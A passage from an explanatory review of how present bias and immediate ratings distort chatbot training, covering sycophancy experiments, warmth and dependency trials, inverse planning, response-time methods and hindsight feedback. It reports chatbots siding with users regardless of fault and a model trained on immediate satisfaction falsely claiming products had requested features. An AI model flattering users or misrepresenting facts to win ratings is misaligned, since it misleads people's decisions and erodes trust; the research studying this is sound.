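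The reward model sometimes scored the more directive answer higher. It gave the two replies to the hungry user scores of 0.84 and −0.14. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that raters would choose the directive reply 73 per cent of the time. But across all the conversations, the model's scores did not reproduce the preference seen in the thumbs ratings. Anthropic had trained it to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset the effect. The grader also sometimes classed two answers with the same advice differently because one included "but you know best", which would make any real preference harder to detect.

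### Who presses the button?

All these ratings are voluntary. As Anthropic points out, people are more likely to rate a conversation that was notably good or bad. Pressing the button also sends the company the full conversation, which might put off people discussing their marriage or health.

Timing makes the selection worse. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot to draft a difficult message, and 900 of them like the draft. If 5 per cent of each group press a button straight away, the company receives 45 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down. Later, 400 people regret sending the message, but only 1 per cent of them return to the conversation to press thumbs-down, which adds 4 more. The final score is 83 per cent positive, although 40 per cent of users regret sending the message.

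More ratings of this kind would not reveal the problem. The company would have to contact users from randomly chosen conversations some weeks later, including those who never gave a rating. Even then, people whose lives had been badly disrupted might be less likely to reply.

### Experiments with flattery

Experiments remove many of these difficulties because researchers can decide who gets a flattering answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattering answers were. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum's users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

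They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about such a dispute, imagined themselves as the writer and saw either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take their side or not to. Participants in both experiments answered on scales from 1 to 7.

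| Effect of the flattering version | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and again find that a single conversation made people less willing to take responsibility.

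Persuasion explains these higher ratings at least as well as present bias does. The results look like present bias because the flattery is pleasant now and the damage to a friendship comes later. But a present-biased person would see that an apology was due and put it off, whereas the participants became more convinced that they had nothing to apologise for. Someone who believes that will naturally think a chatbot that agrees with them gives good advice.

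The experiment with imagined disputes supports this reading. Its participants were not the people being flattered, so they should have enjoyed the flattery less, yet their ratings favored the flattering answers by just as much as in the other experiment. This also suggests that developers may not avoid the problem by using paid annotators. The results show no sign that people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own, which Shapira and colleagues had conjectured. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments differed in other ways and these participants were asked to put themselves in the writer's place.

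It is harder to tell whether the participants' new beliefs were false. Strangers on Reddit had at least judged the imagined disputes, but in the live experiment the chatbot heard only one side, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also collected the ratings straight afterwards, so we don't know whether anyone later wished they had apologised.

### Month-long trials

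Longer trials can show whether people keep enjoying a chatbot and whether they benefit from using it. In 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used it most, whether they spoke or typed. But participants decided how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more.

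*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers made five versions of one of Meta's Llama models by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100 except in the last row.

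| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first conversation | +11 |
| Engaging, twentieth conversation | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | No clear difference |
| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended, average over the month | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future, after the month | +5.8 |
| Emotional and social health, after the month | No clear difference |

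Over the weeks, people found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. A developer who asked only on the first day would overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. But people still found the warm versions more engaging in the fourth week, so asking then would have favoured them too. At the same rate of change, the gap would have taken about 11 more conversations to close. Optimisation can turn even a small lead into a large difference in behaviour, so later ratings of this kind might do little to stop developers making their chatbots warmer.

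Participants gave every rating immediately after a conversation, so the fall in ratings is not a sign of present bias. Their experience of the chatbot changed as the novelty wore off. If they had expected the early appeal to last, that would suggest projection bias, but the researchers did not ask them for forecasts.

People liked the moderately warm version most and also became most attached to it, while the warmest one put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the most popular version, and that models had been getting warmer each year. Ratings alone would therefore push developers towards the version that creates the most attachment, but no warmer.

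The benefits to mood did not lead to better health. The estimates for emotional and social health are precise enough to rule out anything but small effects in either direction. Sharma and colleagues cite another randomised trial, by Luettgau and colleagues, that also found no lasting benefit to wellbeing from sustained conversations with AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to talk about personal matters found their conversations more engaging at first than people assigned to talk about politics did, but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations.

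Kirk and colleagues also classed 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they became sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. That figure overstates the effect of warmth, since sadness rose in every group, mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Comparing the groups gives a better estimate. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. Among people who also talked about personal matters, about one more did for every 11.

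None of this amounts to regret. After a month with a warm chatbot, people were more interested in AI companionship than those who had used a cold one, although the warm chatbot had not made them healthier or given them more useful answers. They may have learned that they enjoy such company, in which case their later judgment agrees with their earlier one. Or the month may have created a habit, as with the phone users who kept using social media less after the payments to cut back ended. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by taking the chatbot away for several weeks and then asking whether people wanted it back.

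## Can an algorithm work back from biased choices to what a person values?

An algorithm can do this only partly. If it starts from a correct description of someone's bias, it can use their choices to estimate both how strong the bias is and what they value. But very different values can fit the same choices equally well, even with unlimited data. Developers can rule out some of these values by adding facts about what people want, or by asking people at different times. Researchers have tested nearly all of these methods only on simulated people.

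### Inverse planning

Most attempts use inverse planning, also called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers first model how a person's values and biases lead to choices, then look for the values and biases that would make the observed choices likely.

Evans and colleagues built a model of this kind for simulated people walking to lunch. Its first part sets how reliably a walker picks the best option:

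probability of an action ∝ exp(α × expected value)

If α is 0, the walker chooses at random, and if α is very large, the walker nearly always takes the best option. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in values multiplied by α. The second part is hyperbolic discounting, so a benefit d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value.

Each restaurant gives one benefit on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent temptation. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 afterwards, and a meal at the vegetarian café is worth 2 on arrival and 4 afterwards. A walker five steps from the doughnut shop and seven from the café values the doughnut at 6/6 − 4/7 = 0.43 and the café at 2/8 + 4/9 = 0.69, so they set out for the café. At the doughnut shop's door, two steps from the café, they value the doughnut at 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café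 at 2/3 + 4/4 = 1.67, so they go in.

To work backwards, the algorithm goes through a large grid of possible walkers. They differ in how much they value each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptation, and how randomly they choose. For each walker, the algorithm calculates the probability of the observed walks and multiplies it by the probability assigned to that kind of walker beforehand.

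Even one walk can be informative. Suppose someone who knows the town passes up a nearby doughnut shop, heads towards the café and then stops at a second, identical doughnut shop on the way. Either they choose very randomly or they are naive about their own discounting. If they are naive, the café must be worth more to them than a doughnut, or they wouldn't have set out for it. But it can't be worth much more, or they would have walked past the shop.

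Evans and colleagues then gave the model three walks by the same person, who ended up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. On the way to the café, the person took a long route that avoided a doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that this person prefers doughnuts and can explain the café trip only as a random error. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café, because someone who simply preferred doughnuts would have had no reason to make the detour. This is weak evidence for the café, whereas a count of visits would favor doughnuts. The probability rises if the model assumes that people rarely choose at random.

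### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and usually went to the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut stop and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour, ahead of alternatives such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

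In the second experiment, 71 people saw one walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than simple preferences or mistaken beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop was open. The model gave the same three explanations the highest scores.

In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three walks, and 27 of them (54 per cent) concluded that the walker preferred the café. This shows that many people don't simply count visits, but the majority is too small to show that most people would reach the same conclusion.

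These experiments test whether the model's explanations of behaviour match people's. They can't show that either the model's explanations or the judges' were right about anyone's values, because the walker was fictional. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than other people's guesses.

### Three gym members who behave identically

Skalse and Abate's gym example of time inconsistency also shows how little behaviour can reveal about what a person values. If a person weights a reward at delay t by 1/(1 + t), the plan to buy a membership and exercise is worth 1 at the start, but exercising is worth −1 at the gym door. A naive person therefore buys the membership and then goes home.

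Other values produce exactly the same behaviour. The table compares the original gym member, Person 1, with two other naive people who discount the same way.

| | Buying | Exercising | Later benefit | Best plan that begins with buying, at the start | Exercising, at the gym door | Exercising, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1 | −16 | 30 | 1 | −1 | 14 |
| Person 2 | 0.5 | −7 | 12 | 1 | −1 | 5 |
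| Person 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Going home is worth 0 to all of them. If they choose by the formula above with α = 1, each buys a membership 73 per cent of the time and, once at the gym door, exercises 27 per cent of the time. Yet by their own undiscounted values, the first two would be better off exercising, while the third just likes having a membership. An AI system designed to correct for present bias should encourage the first two to exercise and leave the third alone. Watching them for longer won't help it tell them apart, even if it knows exactly how they discount.

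Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. For any set of rewards, there are others that shift the value the person sees at that moment in every action in a given situation by the same amount. The person's choices stay the same because they depend only on differences in value between actions. For both naive and sophisticated people, unlimited data on behaviour can rule out every set of rewards except those related in this way.

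If a person discounts exponentially, this ambiguity is harmless as long as the developer plans with the same discount rate, because every set of rewards that fits the person's behaviour leads to the same actions. But correcting for present bias means planning with a different discount function from the person's. Skalse and Abate show that if the two functions give different weights to a one-step delay, then for every set of rewards there is another that fits the person's behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour under the new function. This holds in any environment where the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state, which covers almost all environments. If the functions differ only at longer delays, the problem still arises in some environments.

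The theorems assume that the person's situation has a finite number of states and always ends within a fixed number of steps. They also assume that any action in any state might be rewarding in itself, which causes much of the ambiguity. If the developer knows that the membership is merely a cost of 1, only the first row of the table fits. Evans and colleagues' model similarly avoids much of the ambiguity by assuming that only restaurants have value and that each is worth the same on every walk.

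It is reasonable to assume that few people want a gym membership for its own sake. Chatbot developers can't as easily assume the same about reassurance, because many people do want it for its own sake.

### Can behaviour separate values from biases?

Skalse and Abate assume that the developer knows how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and show that nothing about the person's values can then be inferred from their behaviour. This is because, for any behaviour and any set of values, some possible way of planning turns those values into that behaviour. For example, the person might act that way whatever they valued.

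The founder who asked for criticism on Sunday and chose praise on Tuesday could therefore be:

- someone who values the success of her business but is present-biased
- someone who wants exactly what she chooses at each moment and makes no mistakes
- someone who wants her business to fail and always does the opposite of what her aims require
- someone who values nothing and chooses out of habit

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify the right one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's values and way of planning. By this measure, the second and fourth explanations are among the simplest, because a program that predicts the founder's choices needs only a few more lines to specify that she values whatever she does, or that she values nothing. Describing her goals and biases separately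 takes a longer program. The third explanation is about as long as the first, since it only reverses the values and the planning. The argument depends partly on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the right answer is short, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

If an AI system can't rule out any values, then whatever it does, some set of values that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they can't derive from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

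A developer can easily dismiss the stranger explanations, such as the founder wanting to fail, by assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want. But that assumption doesn't decide between the first two explanations, which is the choice developers face. Asking the founder what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. On Sunday she might have asked for criticism because it sounded like the right thing to say.

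In a similar result from economics, Strack and Taubinsky showed that the same record of revised work plans can fit a β of 0.15 or 8.17, depending on what the researcher assumes about how burdensome the work is. They were trying to distinguish bias from new information or changing circumstances, while Armstrong and Mindermann were trying to distinguish it from values. More data of the same kind doesn't help with either problem.

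### Learning the bias from data

A developer who doesn't know how people plan could try to learn that from their behavior, along with what they value. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of what can happen when an algorithm assumes the wrong bias. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but finishes late because they underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

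Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then used it to infer what the person valued. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. One version of the method also used 7,000 tasks for which the researchers already knew the person's values. The other version instead assumed that the person was close to rational.

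They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around a grid in search of rewards. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect choices | Assume random errors only | Learn the bias, with known values in some tasks | Learn the bias, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
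| Naive | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Sophisticated | 88% | 77% | 92% | 88% |
| Naive, with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Sophisticated, with random errors | 52% | 75% | 99% | 77% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

Real people are likely to be both biased and erratic, so the third and fourth rows matter most. In these rows, learning the bias without known values did about as well as assuming that all errors are random. Learning it with the help of tasks where the values were known did much better. To do the same for a chatbot, a developer would need many conversations in which they already knew what the user wanted on reflection.

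The networks also planned imperfectly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed perfect choices, the score for the naive person without random errors rose to 96 per cent, higher than either learned version's. Imperfect planning may matter less now that neural networks are more capable. But the second version still depended on its starting assumption, and its average score fell to about 3 per cent when Shah and colleagues didn't first train the network to plan rationally.

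### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an algorithm can learn more about a person's values from biased choices than from perfectly rational ones, provided it knows the bias. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including hyperbolic discounting, in small random environments. Seven of these, at some strength of the bias, let the algorithm infer values more accurately than rational choices did.

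A driving simulation shows why. A driver merges into traffic, and the algorithm tries to work out which of four sets of preferences the driver has, including how much they care about speed. A driver who plans far ahead merges in much the same way whatever their preferences. One who looks only a few moments ahead swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and otherwise merges normally. The algorithm typically gave the true preferences a probability of 25 per cent when the driver was far-sighted, which is no better than guessing, and about 50 per cent when the driver was the most short-sighted.

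A tempting reward can be informative in the same way. In another simulation, a rational person always walked to the larger of two rewards, so an observer could learn nothing about the smaller one from their behaviour. A short-sighted person went to the nearer, smaller reward if they valued it at all, so an observer could tell whether they did.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because Chan and colleagues gave the algorithm a short list of possible values. In the random environments, for example, only three states could carry a reward and each reward could be one of only four numbers, which leaves 64 possibilities. With so few candidates, there may be no other candidate that fits the same behaviour.

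Chan and colleagues also tested the algorithm when it was wrong about the bias. If it treated a biased person's mistakes as random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. If it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it often still did much better than when it assumed random errors. This is encouraging for developers who have only a rough estimate of β, but it doesn't help those who correct for present bias when the real cause is a false belief.

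### Asking at more than one time

Asking people to choose in advance gives developers evidence that on-the-spot ratings don't contain. Take the user who wants to know whether to lend his brother money. Let A be the immediate advantage of the candid answer over the agreeable one, and L its later advantage. His choices then reveal two differences:

on the spot: A + βL = −0.2

in advance: β(A + L) = 0.4

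There are three unknowns and only two equations, so many combinations fit.

| β | Immediate advantage A | Later advantage L | Full advantage A + L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.75 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The candid answer is better in every row, so the developer can rank the answers correctly without knowing β. But its advantage could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2 or more.

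The developer could settle this with one more comparison, asking him to choose on the spot between two answers that are equally pleasant to read, only one of which has the later benefit. If the difference is 0.8, βL = 0.8. The first equation then gives A = −1, and the second gives β = 0.4. Augenblick and Rabin used the same principle in their experiment on dull work, varying when people worked while keeping the payment date fixed.

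The developer would need about 400 choices to tell a 55–45 split from an even one with reasonable confidence. The calculation assumes that he learns nothing between the two occasions and is equally consistent on both. It also treats β as a mistake to remove, but someone who thinks that people are too strict when they plan ahead could fit the same numbers and draw the opposite conclusion.

An advance request can be useful even if a system never works out someone's values in full. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) describes a passenger who asks a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, where the passenger would take control and stop. The car could instead take a detour that is two steps longer. In the model, the passenger takes over only if the car's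 choice seems worse than their own by enough to outweigh the effort of intervening. The car therefore needs to predict when the passenger will take over, rather than learn everything they value. Çelikok and colleagues tested the approach only on simulated people.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain this, treats a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If r is the difference in value and the threshold is 1, then

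probability of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))

average decision time = tanh(r) / r

| Difference r | Choose the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Between the last two rows, the choices hardly change, but the decision time falls by almost a third. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use such differences in timing to train reward models. They prove that when preferences are strong, a simple reward model needs far less data if it also learns from response times. The improvement also held in tests with neural networks trained on a large collection of AI-generated images, though the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times.

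Response times can also help when raters disagree. Suppose nine raters in ten prefer the agreeable answer by 0.3 units of utility, while the tenth prefers the candid one by 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeable answer wins 52 per cent of comparisons, although the average preference favours the candid one by 0.13. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues prove in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that response times can recover this average even if each rater is anonymous and makes only one choice.

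The method was tested on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller payment today and a larger one after a delay of between a day and a year. With 5,000 decisions, the similarity between the estimate and the participants' average preferences was about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The standard method reached 0.993 to 0.994, so the practical gain was small.

The recovered average includes the participants' impatience. Someone who grabs a bag of crisps without hesitation has a strong preference at that moment, and the fast response only confirms that. Response times therefore help a developer measure on-the-spot preferences more accurately, but they don't show how much of a preference comes from present bias.

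Response times are also hard to interpret when raters judge text, because a rater who takes a long time may find the choice difficult or may just be reading a long answer. Sawarni and colleagues allow for a fixed delay before the decision begins, but note that in language tasks this delay may depend on the text. Developers would have to separate reading time from decision time, and Echenique and colleagues report that standard preference datasets don't record response times at all.

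### Giving suspect ratings less weight

The method in which an AI judge screens human ratings doesn't try to reconstruct how anyone plans. Horter and colleagues instead give each rating its own reliability, which multiplies the difference in rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula:

reliability = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(t − D)))

D is the judge's estimate of the probability that a bias explains the rater's choice, t is a threshold, and c controls how sharply reliability falls as D rises past t. With t = 0.5 and c = 10, a rating has a reliability of 0.95 if D is 0.2 and 0.02 if D is 0.9.

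Giving raters separate reliability values can reverse a biased majority, which a single low value for everybody can't do. If there are three biased ratings for every sound one, the reward model favours the better answer once the biased ratings have less than a third of the sound ones' reliability. In the larger of the two datasets, with about 29,000 questions, a language model chose the unbiased answer 42 per cent of the time before any of this training, 2 per cent after ordinary training on such a mixture, and 68 per cent after training with the new method. With five biased ratings for every sound one, the new method still reached 54 per cent.

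The results depended heavily on how well the judge could recognise each bias. For the 21 biases that it identified in more than 85 per cent of pairs, the method raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points. For the four that it identified in less than 55 per cent of pairs, the increase was at most 1 point.

Applying this to present bias would be harder. The judge can recognise a fallacy in a logic puzzle from the text, but to recognise present bias in the lending example, it would have to determine that the candid answer's later benefit outweighs the pleasure of agreement for this user. A judge that could do this could also choose the better answer without the human rating. Errors would lead it to dismiss the ratings of people who sincerely want reassurance. The judge's assessment would then serve as the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say every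 such method needs.

### Why there are so few tests on people

Chan and colleagues explain that researchers rely on simulations because checking an algorithm's answer requires knowing what the person really values. Researchers can look up a simulated person's values, but they have to infer a real person's values from behaviour or self-reports. If the algorithm and the check rely on the same false assumption about human bias, their results can agree and still be wrong.

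The two exceptions don't solve this problem. Evans and colleagues used human judges but simulated the walkers. Echenique and colleagues used real choices but calculated the "true" preferences from the same people's choices, without removing any impatience.

A developer could still test a correction by fitting it to some of a user's on-the-spot ratings and checking whether it predicts, better than an ordinary reward model, which answers that user asks for in advance. Failure would show that the correction had misjudged how the user's preferences change with time, though success wouldn't prove that the advance choices reflect the user's real values.

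## Does feedback given after the outcome is known train better models?

In experiments with simulated shops, chatbots gave more honest advice when they learned from feedback given after the outcome than when they learned from immediate ratings. The method works because raters can see by then whether their hopes were false. It does less to correct present bias, since people can know exactly what will happen and still give it too little weight. Developers have begun to train models on real outcomes, but mostly ones that come quickly or are easy to count, such as clicks.

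### Advice, decision, outcome, rating

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for a television with 8K resolution may leave delighted and find out at home that the set is only 4K. If she rates the chatbot before the delivery, her rating rewards the promise. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for the rating afterwards. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a second model to predict the outcome, so nobody has to wait for a real delivery:

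1. A real or simulated user asks the chatbot for advice.
2. The user decides, for example by buying one of three products or none.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts consequences, simulates what happens next.
4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the outcome rates the service or compares it with another.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these verdicts in the usual way.

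Liang and colleagues explain the benefit with two quantities. The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the user expects from it, given what they now believe. The hindsight value is the utility the world model expects:

foresight value = sum of (user's probability of each outcome × its utility)

hindsight value = sum of (world model's probability of each outcome × its utility)

The chatbot's answer can change the user's probabilities but not the world model's, as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt.

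Suppose a cheap television has a 30 per cent chance of supporting 8K. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to the customer, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0.

| Chatbot's answer | Customer's belief that it has 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the resolution is unknown | 30% | Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Claims that it has 8K | 95% | Buys | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |

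Immediate feedback favours the false claim by 0.9, while hindsight feedback favours honesty by 0.4. Hindsight feedback can still favour honesty when the world model is somewhat inaccurate. If the model put the chance of 8K at 45 per cent, buying would still have a negative value, but at 60 per cent training would reward the false claim. The chatbot can't cause such an error in the world model, but training will exploit one that already exists.

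The simulation must also look far enough ahead. If an evaluator sees N steps of consequences, Liang and colleagues prove that the unseen remainder can change the difference between two answers by at most

R × γ^(N+1) / (1 − γ)

where R is the range of possible rewards in one step and γ is an exponential discount factor. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9 per day, 60 days of consequences leave at most about 0.02 out of account. With γ = 0.99, it takes nearly two years to bring the limit down to 0.1. The more patient the user, the longer the simulation has to run.

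### Shops, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three options, although some listings left features unspecified. The customer had one firm requirement and had to ask about it. The training feedback came from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B rather than from people. The model played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the judge. In a separate check, the model's choice of shop matched that of a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios, which is a small sample.

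The researchers scored a purchase at −1 if it failed the requirement, and otherwise at the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0. The table gives the shopping results for a chatbot based on the smaller Llama-2-7B.

| Training feedback | Satisfaction, −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
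| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A true utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, yet satisfaction was almost perfect. Immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered true utility in the restaurant and course tests, while hindsight feedback raised true utility.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports how training on immediate satisfaction changed what a Llama-3-8B chatbot told customers. Before training, the chatbot claimed that the cheapest product had the desired feature in 12 per cent of cases where the listing showed that it didn't, and in 21 per cent where the listing gave no information. After training, the figures were 68 and 85 per cent. The model's internal estimates of what was true changed much less, so training had mainly affected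 its statements to customers.

Hindsight feedback did not prevent every kind of misleading answer. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two options had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. An evaluator who learns only that the purchase met the requirement has no reason to object. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with a fuller version of hindsight that would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but real customers seldom get that much information.

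### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans to shop with the trained chatbots, each in one of ten scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. They rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

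| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the more honest chatbot. The later ratings differed by more than a point.

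Half the participants finished the whole study in under five minutes, so the "later" rating came only minutes after the first. Nobody paid for a television or lived with one. The researchers also told participants what they needed, which made it easy to tell whether the advice had helped them. People who bought nothing received no new information, so if a chatbot had wrongly steered them away from a suitable product, they had no reason to lower their rating.

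### Would hindsight help a present-biased rater?

The buyers changed their ratings because they learned a fact. A perfectly patient customer would have believed the same false claim and regretted the purchase just as much. Liang and colleagues define utility with exponential discounting, so their theory doesn't include present-biased users either.

Hindsight could help in the lending example, where the agreeable answer is worth 2 units now and the candid one is worth 1 now and 2 later. Suppose the user at first expects only half of that later benefit, then sees a simulation of the bad loan that the candid answer would prevent.

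| User's β | Agreeable answer | Candid answer, before the simulation | Candid answer, after the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 | 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4 | 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.8 |

With a β of 0.75, the average for non-monetary rewards, he changes his mind after reading the simulation. With a β of 0.4, he still prefers the agreeable answer, because the bad loan remains in the future even after he has read about it. A vivid simulation might make the loss feel more immediate, but the shopping study did not test this.

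Simulated outcomes should help paid annotators more. An annotator who favours the agreeable answer because she overlooks its later effects is missing information that a simulation can supply.

Collecting feedback after the outcome is known would help the user with a β of 0.4, because the later benefit would have arrived. But he might then undervalue the past pleasure of a comforting reply. Suppose a comforting reply is worth 3 units now and nothing later, while a stern one is worth 1 now and 1 later. The comforting reply is better, with a total of 3 units against 2. If past pleasures count for only 40 per cent when he looks back, he will rate the comforting reply at 1.2 and the stern one at 1.4, and so prefer the stern one. Training only on later feedback could therefore make a chatbot too stern.

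Hindsight could also help when people don't carry out their plans. The naive gym member in Skalse and Abate's example buys a membership for 1 unit and never exercises. If the simulation includes the failure to exercise, advice to buy the membership scores −1, while advice to pay by the visit scores 0. Liang and colleagues' framework allows for this behaviour, but their simulated customers made only one decision.

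### Bad luck and faulty memory

When people know the outcome of a decision, they tend to rate the same decision higher if it happened to turn out well, which is called outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) told 692 people about a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years to life expectancy but kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants rated a doctor's decision to operate at 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, on a scale from −3 to 3. Even people who thought that outcomes shouldn't count rated successful decisions 0.64 standard deviations higher. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people, contains a similar gap, with average ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

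Some of this luck averages out over many ratings. If a chatbot recommended the operation to thousands of patients, about 92 per cent would survive it, and most ratings would be high. Comparisons cause a problem that is harder to fix when bad outcomes are rare but severe. Suppose one answer recommends an investment that gains 1 unit 95 per cent of the time and loses 40 units otherwise, and the other recommends leaving the money alone. The investment loses 1.05 units on average, so under the Bradley-Terry formula a well-informed rater would reject it 74 per cent of the time.

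A rater who sees a single outcome would choose the investment 73 per cent of the time after a gain and almost never after a loss, or 69 per cent overall. The reward model would therefore rank the investment higher, and collecting more such ratings would not help. The developer could instead show each rater a representative range of outcomes, which is easier with a simulator than in real life.

Feedback given after the outcome is known is also subject to hindsight bias, in which people who know what happened change their estimate of how likely it was. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes this from outcome bias. According to research cited in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), people typically raise their estimates. A user whose loan went unpaid may conclude that the danger was obvious and blame the chatbot for a reasonable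 answer. Showing him the original conversation would remind him what the chatbot said, but to remind him how uncertain things seemed, the developer would need to have recorded his expectations at the time.

### How good are the simulators?

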